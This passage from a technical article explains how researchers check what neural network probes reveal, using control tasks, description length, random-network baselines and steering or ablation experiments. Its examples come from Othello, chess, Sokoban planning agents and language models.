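Disc colours in Othello show how much the choice of V matters. Suppose an activation stores only two numbers, one for whether a disc belongs to the player to move and one for whether that player is Black or White, and all four combinations are equally likely. The activation then contains one bit of information about the disc's colour, but a linear probe can use none of it because it cannot compute the exclusive-or of the two numbers. If the network computed the colour and stored it as a third number, the usable information would rise from zero to one bit, while the mutual information would stay the same.

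"Represented" can mean "easy for this family of probes to extract", but the researcher must choose the family. One argument for linear probes is that neurons and attention heads also start by taking weighted sums of the activation, so later layers can easily use whatever a linear probe can read. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may have this advantage. According to Lee and colleagues, Hewitt and Manning restricted their syntax probe to a linear map for a different reason, which was to keep it from learning to parse sentences by itself.

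### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn without help from the network. For parts of speech, their method has three steps:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 real ones, and keep that tag wherever the word appears.
2. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
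3. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The network cannot have learned the random tags in training, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang also made a control for a relational target, the word that each word in a sentence depends on. In this control, each vocabulary word gets one of three rules at random: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo above its word representations.

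| Target | Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Word it depends on | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Word it depends on | Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

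For parts of speech, replacing the linear probe with the large nonlinear one adds 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Almost none of the extra capacity helps with the real task, so a researcher loses very little by using the linear probe.

The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The nonlinear probe often labelled singular names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected a proper noun and a plural ending separately, then combined them. If so, the mistake came from the probe, but a researcher might attribute it to ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the nonlinear probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so the simpler probe would mislead the researcher more often. Their reply is reasonable if the aim is to find out what can be extracted from ELMo, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what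 ELMo has already computed.

Selectivity has other weaknesses. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the ideal probe for the control task is a lookup table, so selectivity penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language involves much of it. Control accuracy also depends on the activations, because the probe has to identify each word before it can assign its tag. The same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, where words are probably harder to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a similar problem with a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective one tested, although another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite.

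Control tasks are harder to design for board games than for text. Whole positions rarely recur the way words do, so a random label learned for one position would not help the probe label another. The researcher has to assign the random labels to a feature that does recur, such as the square of the first move, and the control then measures only how well the probe memorises the labels for that feature.

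*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a language model's written reasoning would work. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early an activation came. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. They measured each probe by how often it ranked a success above a failure, where chance is 0.5. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

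### Description length

Accuracy does not show how much work a probe had to do. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that work in bits. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as short a message as possible. If a probe gives a label probability p, Alice can send that label in about −log₂ p bits, so a good probe shortens the message. But Bob also needs the probe, so the length of its description counts towards the total.

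One way to calculate the total is to charge for the probe's weights directly, with a lower price for weights that need little precision. The other, called the online code, never sends the probe at all. Alice sends a small first block of labels without compression. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the second, then retrain on both blocks to compress the third, and so on:

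L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the activations make the target obvious, the probe learns it from a few examples, and the labels in later blocks take few bits to encode. If the probe has to memorise random tags, the tag of each word it has not seen before takes many bits.

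Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a large nonlinear probe. At the first layer above the word representations, accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones. With the first method, the description lengths were 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. Without a probe, the message would have taken about 5,100 kilobits. The first method also removes hidden units that the probe doesn't need. The probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. For the real tags, 55 and 35 units remained in the two layers, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

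Accuracy was misleading on ELMo's word representations, which ignore context. The probe scored higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), because a random tag depends only on the word. But the random tags had a longer description length, at 267 kilobits compared with 163 for the real ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes on this layer. The real tags had the shorter description length at all ten sizes, even though the probe was more accurate on the random tags at eight of them.

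Measuring a probe's description length could reveal that the probe searches for chess moves itself, since such a probe would need a long description or many examples. It is less likely to reveal that a probe adds one short step. For example, a nonlinear probe for black and white in Othello has to compute only one exclusive-or per square, which takes few units and few examples, so its description could be short even though it computes the final answer itself.

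### Untrained networks

The random-network baseline tests the probe with the correct labels but on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was almost as accurate at identifying parts of speech on an untrained network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%). But its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the ELMo layer, which suggests that it relied more on recognising individual words when the network was untrained.

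Voita and Titov made the same comparison in bits for a range of targets. Their untrained network kept ELMo's trained word representations but had random weights in every layer above them. The table gives description lengths in kilobits for the word representations alone and for the first layer above them. The last column shows how much of the total reduction in description length the untrained network achieved.

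| Target | Words alone | Untrained | Trained | Share of saving without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 483 | 273 | 209 | 77% |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 158 | 103 | 80 | 71% |
| Role in an event, such as agent | 411 | 306 | 228 | 57% |
| Type of phrase | 1,181 | 877 | 603 | 53% |

For every target in the table, more than half of the saving came from random mixing of nearby words, which the probe then learned to interpret. This share varies enough between targets that one target's baseline is a poor predictor of another's.

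This baseline has the same limitation as the one in chess, where the bilinear probe's 15% accuracy on an untrained copy of Leela doesn't show what the probe could compute from a well-organised representation of the position.

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks, including adding binary numbers and searching graphs. In several tasks, the prediction loss barely improved over a wide range of training budgets and then fell sharply. To find out whether the networks had learned anything useful before the fall, the team trained linear probes on 10,000 examples to read values that a textbook algorithm would compute along the way, such as the carries in addition. As a baseline, they did the same on networks with the same architecture but random weights.

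Carries show why even a linear probe needs this baseline. Number the binary digits from the right, starting at 0, and let xⱼ and yⱼ be the digits of the two numbers at place j. The carry into place i is 1 exactly when:

Σ_{j<i} 2ʲ (xⱼ + yⱼ) ≥ 2ⁱ

A carry occurs when a weighted sum of the input digits reaches a threshold, so a linear probe with access to those digits could compute any carry itself. This includes the last carry in 16-digit addition, which depends on all 32 digits. Probing an untrained network tests whether the probe can find suitable weights when the digits are present but scrambled.

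The trained networks had learned carries for the first few places before the loss fell. Naidu and colleagues call such values quiet features, because they appear while the network's performance barely changes. To test whether a fully trained network used the carries, the team moved its activations just far enough to reach the probe's decision boundary. In 16-digit addition, this raised the loss from 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Removing another quiet feature, the next digit of the first number, had no effect in 16-digit addition but raised the loss to 0.79 in 32-digit addition.

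### Accidental exclusive-ors

A linear probe may also succeed on a combination of features that the network had no reason to compute. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah claimed that if a language model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their exclusive-or, even when the exclusive-or has no obvious use. Sam Marks ran experiments to disprove this, but reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) that Shah was right.

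One explanation needs only a neuron with random weights. Suppose an activation contains two bits, a and b, and a neuron computes r = ReLU(w₁a + w₂b + w₀). Write r(a, b) for its output in each of the four cases. Every function of two bits has the form:

r = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + D ab, where D = r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0)

With random weights, a probe can recover the product ab from a weighted sum of the neuron's output r and the input bits a and b, unless the neuron is off for all four inputs or on for all four. The exclusive-or equals a + b − 2ab, so it is also a weighted sum of r, a and b. For example, if r = ReLU(a + b − 1), then r is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, so a + b − 2r is exactly the exclusive-or.

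In a real network, the neuron also responds to many other features, so the probe would have to average over many neurons and might only partly recover the exclusive-or. A commenter on the post suggested that such combinations arise naturally when a network packs many features into shared neurons. A neuron that helps compute two features is closer to saturation when both are active, so the representation of one feature depends slightly on the other.

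Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the strongest form of Shah's claim, since a linear probe cannot read the colour of its discs. The activation has 512 numbers and the network would need only 64 more directions, one for each square, so lack of room doesn't explain the failure. Perhaps few neurons respond to both ownership and whose turn it is, since the network can predict legal moves from ownership alone. Researchers cannot assume in advance whether a linear probe can read an exclusive-or.

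Where accidental exclusive-ors exist, they can cause errors in probes for simpler features. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth on statements that contain no negation. On those statements, "true" and "exactly one of true and negated" have identical labels, so the probe may learn a mixture of the two. On negated statements, the exclusive-or is the opposite of truth, so that part of the mixture will push the probe's output toward the wrong label.

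### Why complexity cuts both ways

As a target combines more features, a network becomes less likely to represent it by accident. Among 64 binary features, there are 2,016 pairs, 41,664 triples and 635,376 quadruples. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* notes that the number of possible exclusive-ors grows exponentially with the number of features, which makes it hard to believe that a network devotes capacity to each one. The network may instead represent them by accident, without using extra capacity.

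However, only a limited number of exclusive-ors can be readable by accident. Suppose that the 64 features are independent and that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Then their exclusive-ors are uncorrelated. A linear regression on an activation of d numbers has at most d independent inputs, so the R² values for all the exclusive-ors add up to at most d, and the average over any K of them is at most d/K. The table gives this limit for an activation the size of Othello-GPT's and for one ten times larger.

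| Features combined | Possible exclusive-ors | Highest average R², 512 numbers | Highest average R², 5,120 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,016 | 25% | No limit |
| 3 | 41,664 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 4 | 635,376 | 0.08% | 0.8% |

A network can make a few quadruples perfectly readable, but only by making others less readable. If a linear probe accurately reads a quadruple that the researcher chose in advance, the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

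A small probe also could not easily combine the features itself. A probe that could multiply together any two, three or four of the 64 features would need about 679,000 weights. The Leela probe's training set had about 15,750 puzzles, so there would be about 43 weights for every puzzle. A linear probe cannot multiply features, so when it succeeds on a target that combines several of them, the network must have done nearly all of the combining. Success on a target that depends on one or two features would be weaker evidence that the network did this work.

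This reasoning assumes that simpler features can't predict the target. That is true of the exclusive-or of four independent bits, because any three of them give no information about the answer. A carry in binary addition depends on many digits, but it can be computed from a weighted sum of them, and half the time the two digits in the next lower place are enough to determine it. The third move of a chess combination probably lies between these extremes, so a small probe still has to predict it more accurately than simpler features do.

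A small probe's failure is less informative when the target is complex, because the network may have computed part of it. Suppose the target is the exclusive-or of four bits, which takes three two-bit operations. A network might have done two of them, one on each pair of bits, and stored both results. A linear probe that reads only those two results would still score 50%, the same as if the network had computed nothing. A computation with more steps has more unfinished stages at which the probe can fail.

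A result that a network has learned to compute can also become harder for a probe to read. Many of the quiet features that Naidu and colleagues found faded in the networks with the largest training budgets, after the loss had fallen. They suggest that these networks may have switched to other representations, but did not investigate this. A researcher who probed only the best network might have concluded that it had never learned those features.

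A linear probe may also fail because the network packs many features into few neurons. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng distinguish between a network storing a feature as a direction and a linear probe being able to decode it. If a network stores m features, of which at most k are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can recover them from a number of neurons that grows only as k log(m/k). With so few neurons, features could be present as directions but overlap too much for a linear probe to separate them.

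When a small probe fails, the obvious response is to try a larger one, but the larger probe may compute the answer itself. On Hewitt and Liang's relational target, moving from a bilinear probe to a nonlinear one raised accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3%, but control accuracy rose from 82.4% to 93.0%. The larger probe may have extracted information that the bilinear one could not, or it may have computed more of the answer from word identities. The fall in selectivity is also hard to compare with the results for parts of speech, because three random rules are easier to memorise than 45 random tags.

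*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends using the least expressive probe that works, along with a control task, to guard against probes that compute the answer themselves. More flexible methods have the same problem. The survey cites a finding that a sufficiently complex map can match even an untrained network to a chosen algorithm.

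Hewitt and Liang found that restricting the larger probes partly helped. With each probe tuned for both accuracy and selectivity, the bilinear probe scored 91.0% on the real task and 83.1% on the random control task. A nonlinear probe with two hidden layers of 50 units scored 92.8% and 89.8%. Hewitt and Liang took the remaining 1.8-point gap on the real task as a sign that ELMo stores some information about syntax in a form that no bilinear probe can read. But the nonlinear probe scored 6.7 points higher on the control task, so its capacity could also account for the gap.

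## Testing whether the network uses what a probe reads

Suppose a probe has the right labels and the right form, beats every simple feature the researcher can think of, and is too small to compute the answer itself. Its success is then good evidence that the network has computed the target, but the network may still not use that result. It may compute a quantity in an early layer and carry a copy to later layers, where it no longer matters. It may also encode a quantity only as a by-product of something useful.

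### Readable and used information

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data where a property such as the tense of the verb could not help with the task. Probes could still read the property well above chance. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) removed the information that a probe reads and measured how much worse the network then did its task. They found that probe accuracy was an unreliable guide to how much the network relied on a property.

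Balogh and Jelasity found a similar gap in chess. They trained some of their networks both to predict moves and to support a board probe, hoping that a clearer internal representation of the board would lead to fewer illegal moves, but it made almost no difference.

Researchers intervene on a probe's direction in two main ways. They can remove the information by deleting the part of the activation that lies along the direction, or they can steer the network by pushing the activation towards a different answer. Let g be the activation and w_k the probe's weights for answer k, so that the probe's score for k is w_k·g. The simplest steering edit adds the weights to the activation:

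g' = g + w_k

Adding w_k to g changes the score for k from w_k·g to w_k·g + ‖w_k‖², so it always rises. The score for another answer j changes by w_j·w_k, which can be positive or negative, so k may still not have the highest score. Even if it does, the network's output changes only if later layers respond to movement along w_k.

Steering is usually the more demanding test. Removal only has to make the network do worse, which almost any damage can do, while steering has to produce the particular new behaviour the researcher predicted. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) defends simple steering as a fair test because it pushes the activation along the same direction that the probe reads. If it fails, other forms of steering may still work, but the researcher can no longer assume that a direction good for reading is also good for control.

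Unlike an edited disc in Othello, an edited plan can't be checked against a set of rules. The most thorough attempts to edit plans come from a game other than Othello.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

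The network in these studies is the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is recurrent, meaning it carries its activations over from one move to the next. Before each move, it makes three passes, called ticks, through its three layers, for a total of nine successive layers of computation. Each layer's main memory holds 32 numbers for each square of the grid. The DRC learns by trial and error from rewards, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. It solves more levels when it gets extra time before its first move. A planner would do this, but so might a set of rules of thumb that improves with repetition.

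Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside the network. They guessed that it would store the plan square by square, and chose two targets for each square:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if ever?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if ever?

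Each target has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The team labeled the squares by letting the agent finish each level and then checking what it had done. This gives every square one correct label without anyone having to know the best plan. However, the labels record only the next event on each square, so if two boxes will cross a square in different directions, the label leaves out the second.

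### Reading the plan

The team's main probe received only the 32 numbers for a single square at one layer. With five possible answers, it had 5 × 32 = 160 weights. A probe this small cannot search for a solution, and its only information about the rest of the grid is what the network has already encoded in those 32 numbers.

Because most squares have the label "never", a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that label. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which scores the probe on each of the five labels separately and averages the results. At every layer, probes on the network's activations scored far higher than probes on the raw picture of the level. Giving the probe a three-by-three patch of squares, and 1,440 weights, helped very little with the activations but a lot with the raw picture. The network seems to store each part of the plan at the square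 it concerns.

The raw picture is a fairly weak baseline, though. A probe on one square of it receives only what is there now, and even the larger patch leaves out most of the grid. A probe on the network could beat both if the network encoded simple facts, such as the direction of the nearest target. The comparison does not distinguish those facts from a plan, so the case for a plan depends more on the other experiments.

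In one experiment, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose over those ticks, although nothing on the grid changed. These scores measure how well the decoded plan matches what the agent later did, not whether the plan is good. But the team also tested versions of the network from the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read the plan from a version, the more additional levels that version tended to solve when given extra ticks.

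Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the agent also gains time to compute by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. During these circles, the probe's F1 score for box directions rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar moments in other levels. When the researchers forced the agent to wait six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared.

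### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent follows the plan that the probes read, Bush and colleagues built two types of level, each with a short route and a long one. In the first type, the agent has to walk to the part of the grid that contains the boxes. In the second, it has to push a box to a target. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

The team added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired movement to the start of the long route. They repeated the first edit at every step and the second until the agent had followed it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with the directions of five untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard deviations for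 the untrained probes.

| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained directions did better everywhere, but at least one random direction also worked quite well for changing the agent's route. Five success rates between 0 and 100% can have an average of 27.8 and a standard deviation of 37.9 only if at least one of them is about 70% or higher. A random direction may work here because the edit disturbs squares all along the short route, and any disturbance that makes the agent avoid those squares leaves it only one other route. The box results at the third layer are better evidence, since random directions almost never worked there.

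The team made the 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, so the results cover fewer distinct situations than 200 separate designs would.

### Harder levels and a stricter test

Taufeeque and colleagues tested a DRC with the same design on standard levels from the hardest available set. They also used a more precise edit. For a probe with weights p, activation h and a chosen score α, it is:

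h' = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

If the score p·h is below α, the edit makes the smallest change to the activation that raises the score to exactly α. Otherwise it does nothing. The team also set the scores of the competing answers to zero.

They measured how often the edit changed the agent's action as intended. The edit often failed when it would have pushed a box into a position from which the agent could not easily recover, so they added a best-case figure. For this figure, they tried all three alternatives to the agent's original choice and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping a box. The last column of the table gives the success rate that three independent tries would achieve, calculated from the average figure.

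| Probe | F1 for prediction | Average effect (%) | Best-case effect (%) | Three independent tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 | 87.0 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 | 19.8 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 | 13.2 |

The next-box probe predicted slightly better than the agent-direction probe, and edits using either one affected behaviour much less than edits using the box-direction probe. No one could have predicted from F1 scores of 72 and 74 that the edits would fail more than 90% of the time.

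The best-case figures are close to what three tries would give by chance, so they add little information beyond the averages. On average, about half of the edits for box directions worked. That success rate is far higher than for the other probes but far lower than for changing a disc in Othello.

Taufeeque and colleagues' results for the agent's direction seem to conflict with those of Bush and colleagues, whose edits changed the agent's route in 98.8% of cases. The levels probably explain much of the difference. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent had to walk some distance before it reached any box. On standard levels, it spends much of its time pushing boxes, and its path then depends on where the box has to go. Bush and colleagues also edited several squares on the route at once, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the agent or box was standing.

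### From probes to the planning circuit

Later work on the same kind of network made the probes unnecessary. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the network's 96 channels, each holding one number per square. They found 20 channels that become active where a box will move in a particular direction, 10 that do the same for the agent, and 29 that combine several directions. The probes had been adding up information from these channels.

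When the team erased what these 59 path channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 of the path channels at random lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing along the probes' directions:

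| What the team edited | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action | 98.9–99.7 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Direction of the box probe | 82.5 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Direction of the agent probe | 20.7 |

Both probe figures are best-case results from the earlier study. The gap is largest for the agent's movements, where the probe's direction gave less than half as much control as the channels. A researcher with only the probe would have concluded that the network barely uses its representation of the agent's path. Even 53.2% is probably too low, because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and the agent channels have no effect then.

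The channels also show how the network builds a plan. Its weights first activate a few squares next to boxes and targets. Other weights extend these short paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and favour straight lines over turns. Where a path runs into an obstacle, the network puts a negative value there. The same weights carry that value back along the path and erase its last few squares, which leaves room for a different path. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

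The team used this account to make a prediction that no probe had suggested. If these weights build paths, strengthening them should help the network maintain longer ones. When the team multiplied the weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10-by-10 grids solved a level on a 40-by-40 grid.

The analysis also found that when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the second movement in separate long-term channels until the first is over. The probes' labels had hidden this because they gave only the next movement on each square, and training on such labels need not teach a probe to read those channels correctly.

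It is still unclear whether this amounts to search. Bush and colleagues compare the process to searching from both ends at once. In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network gives each plan a value and picks the best, and the benefit of extra thinking time did not track how much work a standard search program needs on the same level. They had low confidence in this negative result. The steering experiments do not settle the question, because an agent would follow an edited plan the same way regardless of how it normally makes plans.

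### Why plans are harder to edit than discs

A researcher can change one disc in Othello and leave the other 63 squares as they are, but the parts of a plan depend on one another. To move a box's route onto six different squares, the researcher may have to change the labels on the six old squares and the six new ones, as well as the agent's own path, since the agent has to walk around the box wherever the route turns. Editing only one of these squares leaves a plan that contradicts itself. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that some of their edits failed because the activations on the other squares still described the old plan.

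The network can also recompute the plan, much as Othello-GPT partly restored an edited disc in its later layers. The DRC receives the whole level as input again at every step and runs another nine layers of computation. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the agent usually found a better plan and followed it. A good planner should do this, but in an experiment it looks the same as an edit that never changed the plan.

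Repeating the edit at every step avoids this problem, but the researcher may then be forcing one action after another without changing the plan. Bush and colleagues addressed this by decoding the plan after the edit. In their examples, the arrows on squares they had not edited also changed to fit the longer route. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for recurrent networks that predict how an environment will develop. A single edit should set off the whole intended sequence of events, and the result should differ from those of no edit, a random edit or an edit towards the wrong target.

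The right result is also less clear. If an experimenter changes the network's activations to represent a box going left instead of up, many later sequences are compatible with that change, including ones that abandon the new direction at the next step. Bush and colleagues built Sokoban levels where only one other route made sense, which gave them a clear prediction for the whole level but made the levels unlike ordinary puzzles. Taufeeque and colleagues used ordinary puzzles but checked only the next action, which cannot show whether the rest of the plan changed too.

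### What a failed edit shows

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a recurrent network with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by revising its answer over up to 16 rounds. The network keeps two sets of activations, a high-level one and a low-level one that it updates more often. Linear probes on the high-level activations were about 88% accurate at detecting whether a Sudoku cell broke the rule for its row, column or box, and 95.7% accurate at detecting whether the answer to a maze contained a valid path.

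The researchers then removed each probe's direction w, scaled to length 1, from the activation z:

z' = z − (z·w) w

Removing the directions the probe reads had little effect on the network's answers, no more than removing random directions did. The network did depend on the activations as a whole, since erasing the high-level ones at every round lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points and the share of valid maze paths by 32.5.

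Rodrigues and Kang conclude that a probe can read information from directions the network does not depend on. They also looked for important features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, but removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40. They take this as a sign that the computation is spread widely across the activations.

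If a network holds the same information along several directions, deleting one leaves the others in place, so removing a single direction is a weak test of whether the network uses that information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that single-direction removal does not test whether a network needs the information. Researchers can check for leftover information by training a new probe on what remains. In Othello-GPT, a new board probe scored no better than chance after researchers had deleted the first probe's directions. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) warns that a probe restricted to a few dimensions may leave behind other information that a linear probe could still read.

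The network may also use the information along different directions from those the probe reads. In *When and How Long?* (2026), a probe could read the day of the year from a language model that was calculating the time between two dates, but removing the probe's directions did not change the model's answers. The paper then used distributed alignment search, which looks for directions by testing which edits change the output as intended. Removing a four-dimensional subspace found this way at the same layer destroyed the model's performance. The two sets of directions were no closer to each other than random ones.

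One reason for such mismatches lies in how researchers train their probes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed probes that predict a number by linear regression. If the activation is split into directions that are uncorrelated with one another, the probe's weight on each direction is:

w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

Here c is the covariance between the activation along that direction and the target, σ² is the activation's variance along that direction, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Without the penalty (λ = 0), a direction along which the activation hardly varies can get a huge weight.

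Suppose a dataset has 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. The network uses direction A, which has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target. Direction B has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is unrelated to the target, but its sample covariance with the target will typically be about 0.01/√8,000, or 0.00011, by chance.

| | Weight on A | Weight on B |
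|---|---|---|
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| With a penalty (λ = 10,000) | 0.22 | 0.00009 |

Without the penalty, the probe gives B more than twice the weight of A. B varies so little that it typically adds only about 0.01 to the probe's predictions. But an edit along the probe's direction moves the activation mainly along B, which the network does not respond to. A real activation can have thousands of directions like B.

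Emneby and colleagues tested this on the birth years of famous people in the language model Llama-2-7B. They took one person's activation, replaced its component along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. The probe without a penalty had a smaller reading error (0.067) than the probe with one (0.251). But its edits left a squared error of 13.7 in the predicted decade, the same as with no edit. Edits using the probe with the penalty reduced that squared error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from distributed alignment search.

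The team chose the penalty that made the edits work best and evaluated it on the same data, which favours the second probe a little, but a single adjustable number is unlikely to account for such a large gap. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their Sokoban probes with a penalty on the weights, so this fault is probably not the main reason their edits to the agent's direction failed.

A failed edit can also mean that the network uses a related quantity rather than the one the probe reads. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained a transformer on a simple world in which two discs move across a plane. At each moment, the network received only what a fan of 128 rays would detect from a fixed point. Probes could read the discs' positions, but steering along the probes' directions did not move the discs in the network's next prediction.

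The team then trained a map in the opposite direction, from the positions of the discs to an activation, and overwrote the network's activation with the result. This did produce the right prediction, but seemingly because the map's output resembled a partly computed prediction of what the rays would detect next. The network therefore appears not to use the positions themselves, even though a researcher can control it by specifying them.

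Brodjian and colleagues also compared Othello with three simpler versions of the game, and every simplification made the network's representation of the board harder to edit. In one version, players may place a disc next to any disc of their own, and flips are rarer. The legal moves still depend on who owns each disc, and a probe can still read the board well, yet steering worked much less well than in ordinary Othello. So a more complex task does not always make it harder to show that a network uses a representation. A harder game may force the network to work out the board and rely on it, by ruling out other ways of predicting moves that work in an easier game.

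### What a successful edit shows

Edits can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described an illusion that affects activation patching when researchers patch only some directions of an activation. A network with three hidden units is enough to show it. Let the input be x, and let the units and the output be:

a = x,  b = 0,  c = x,  output = 2b + c

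The output always equals x, and the network computes it through c. Unit a contains x but has no connection to the output, while unit b is connected to the output but is never active.

A probe can read x perfectly from the direction that points equally along a and b, because a equals x. Patching this direction means running the network on x = 1 and replacing the activation's component along the direction with the one from a run on x = 5. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as a researcher would expect if the network used this direction to compute its answer. But the patch produced this output by using the difference in a to switch on b, which plays no part in the network's normal operation.

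Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in language models that were choosing the right name to complete a sentence or recalling facts. They suggest checking whether the patch still has an effect without the part of the direction that has no connection to the output. In the example, this leaves only b, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch no longer has any effect.

In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly. A network may spread a real feature over many units, some of which have no connection to the output, and an accurate account of that feature would then count as an illusion. They also attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. Both sides agree that a patch can have the predicted effect without showing how the network normally works, but they disagree about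 how often this happens.

The Sokoban edits could in principle have switched on an unused pathway too. It would be a surprising coincidence if such a pathway led the agent along a complete alternative route and still solved the level, though less surprising because the levels offered only two routes. The later work on channels answers this objection better, because it found the planned paths in the network's ordinary activity, traced the weights that build them, and showed that the agent solves far fewer levels without them.

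A more general objection is that researchers can have too much freedom in choosing how a network corresponds to a proposed algorithm. In many studies, researchers look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable by editing the activations through the map, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm.

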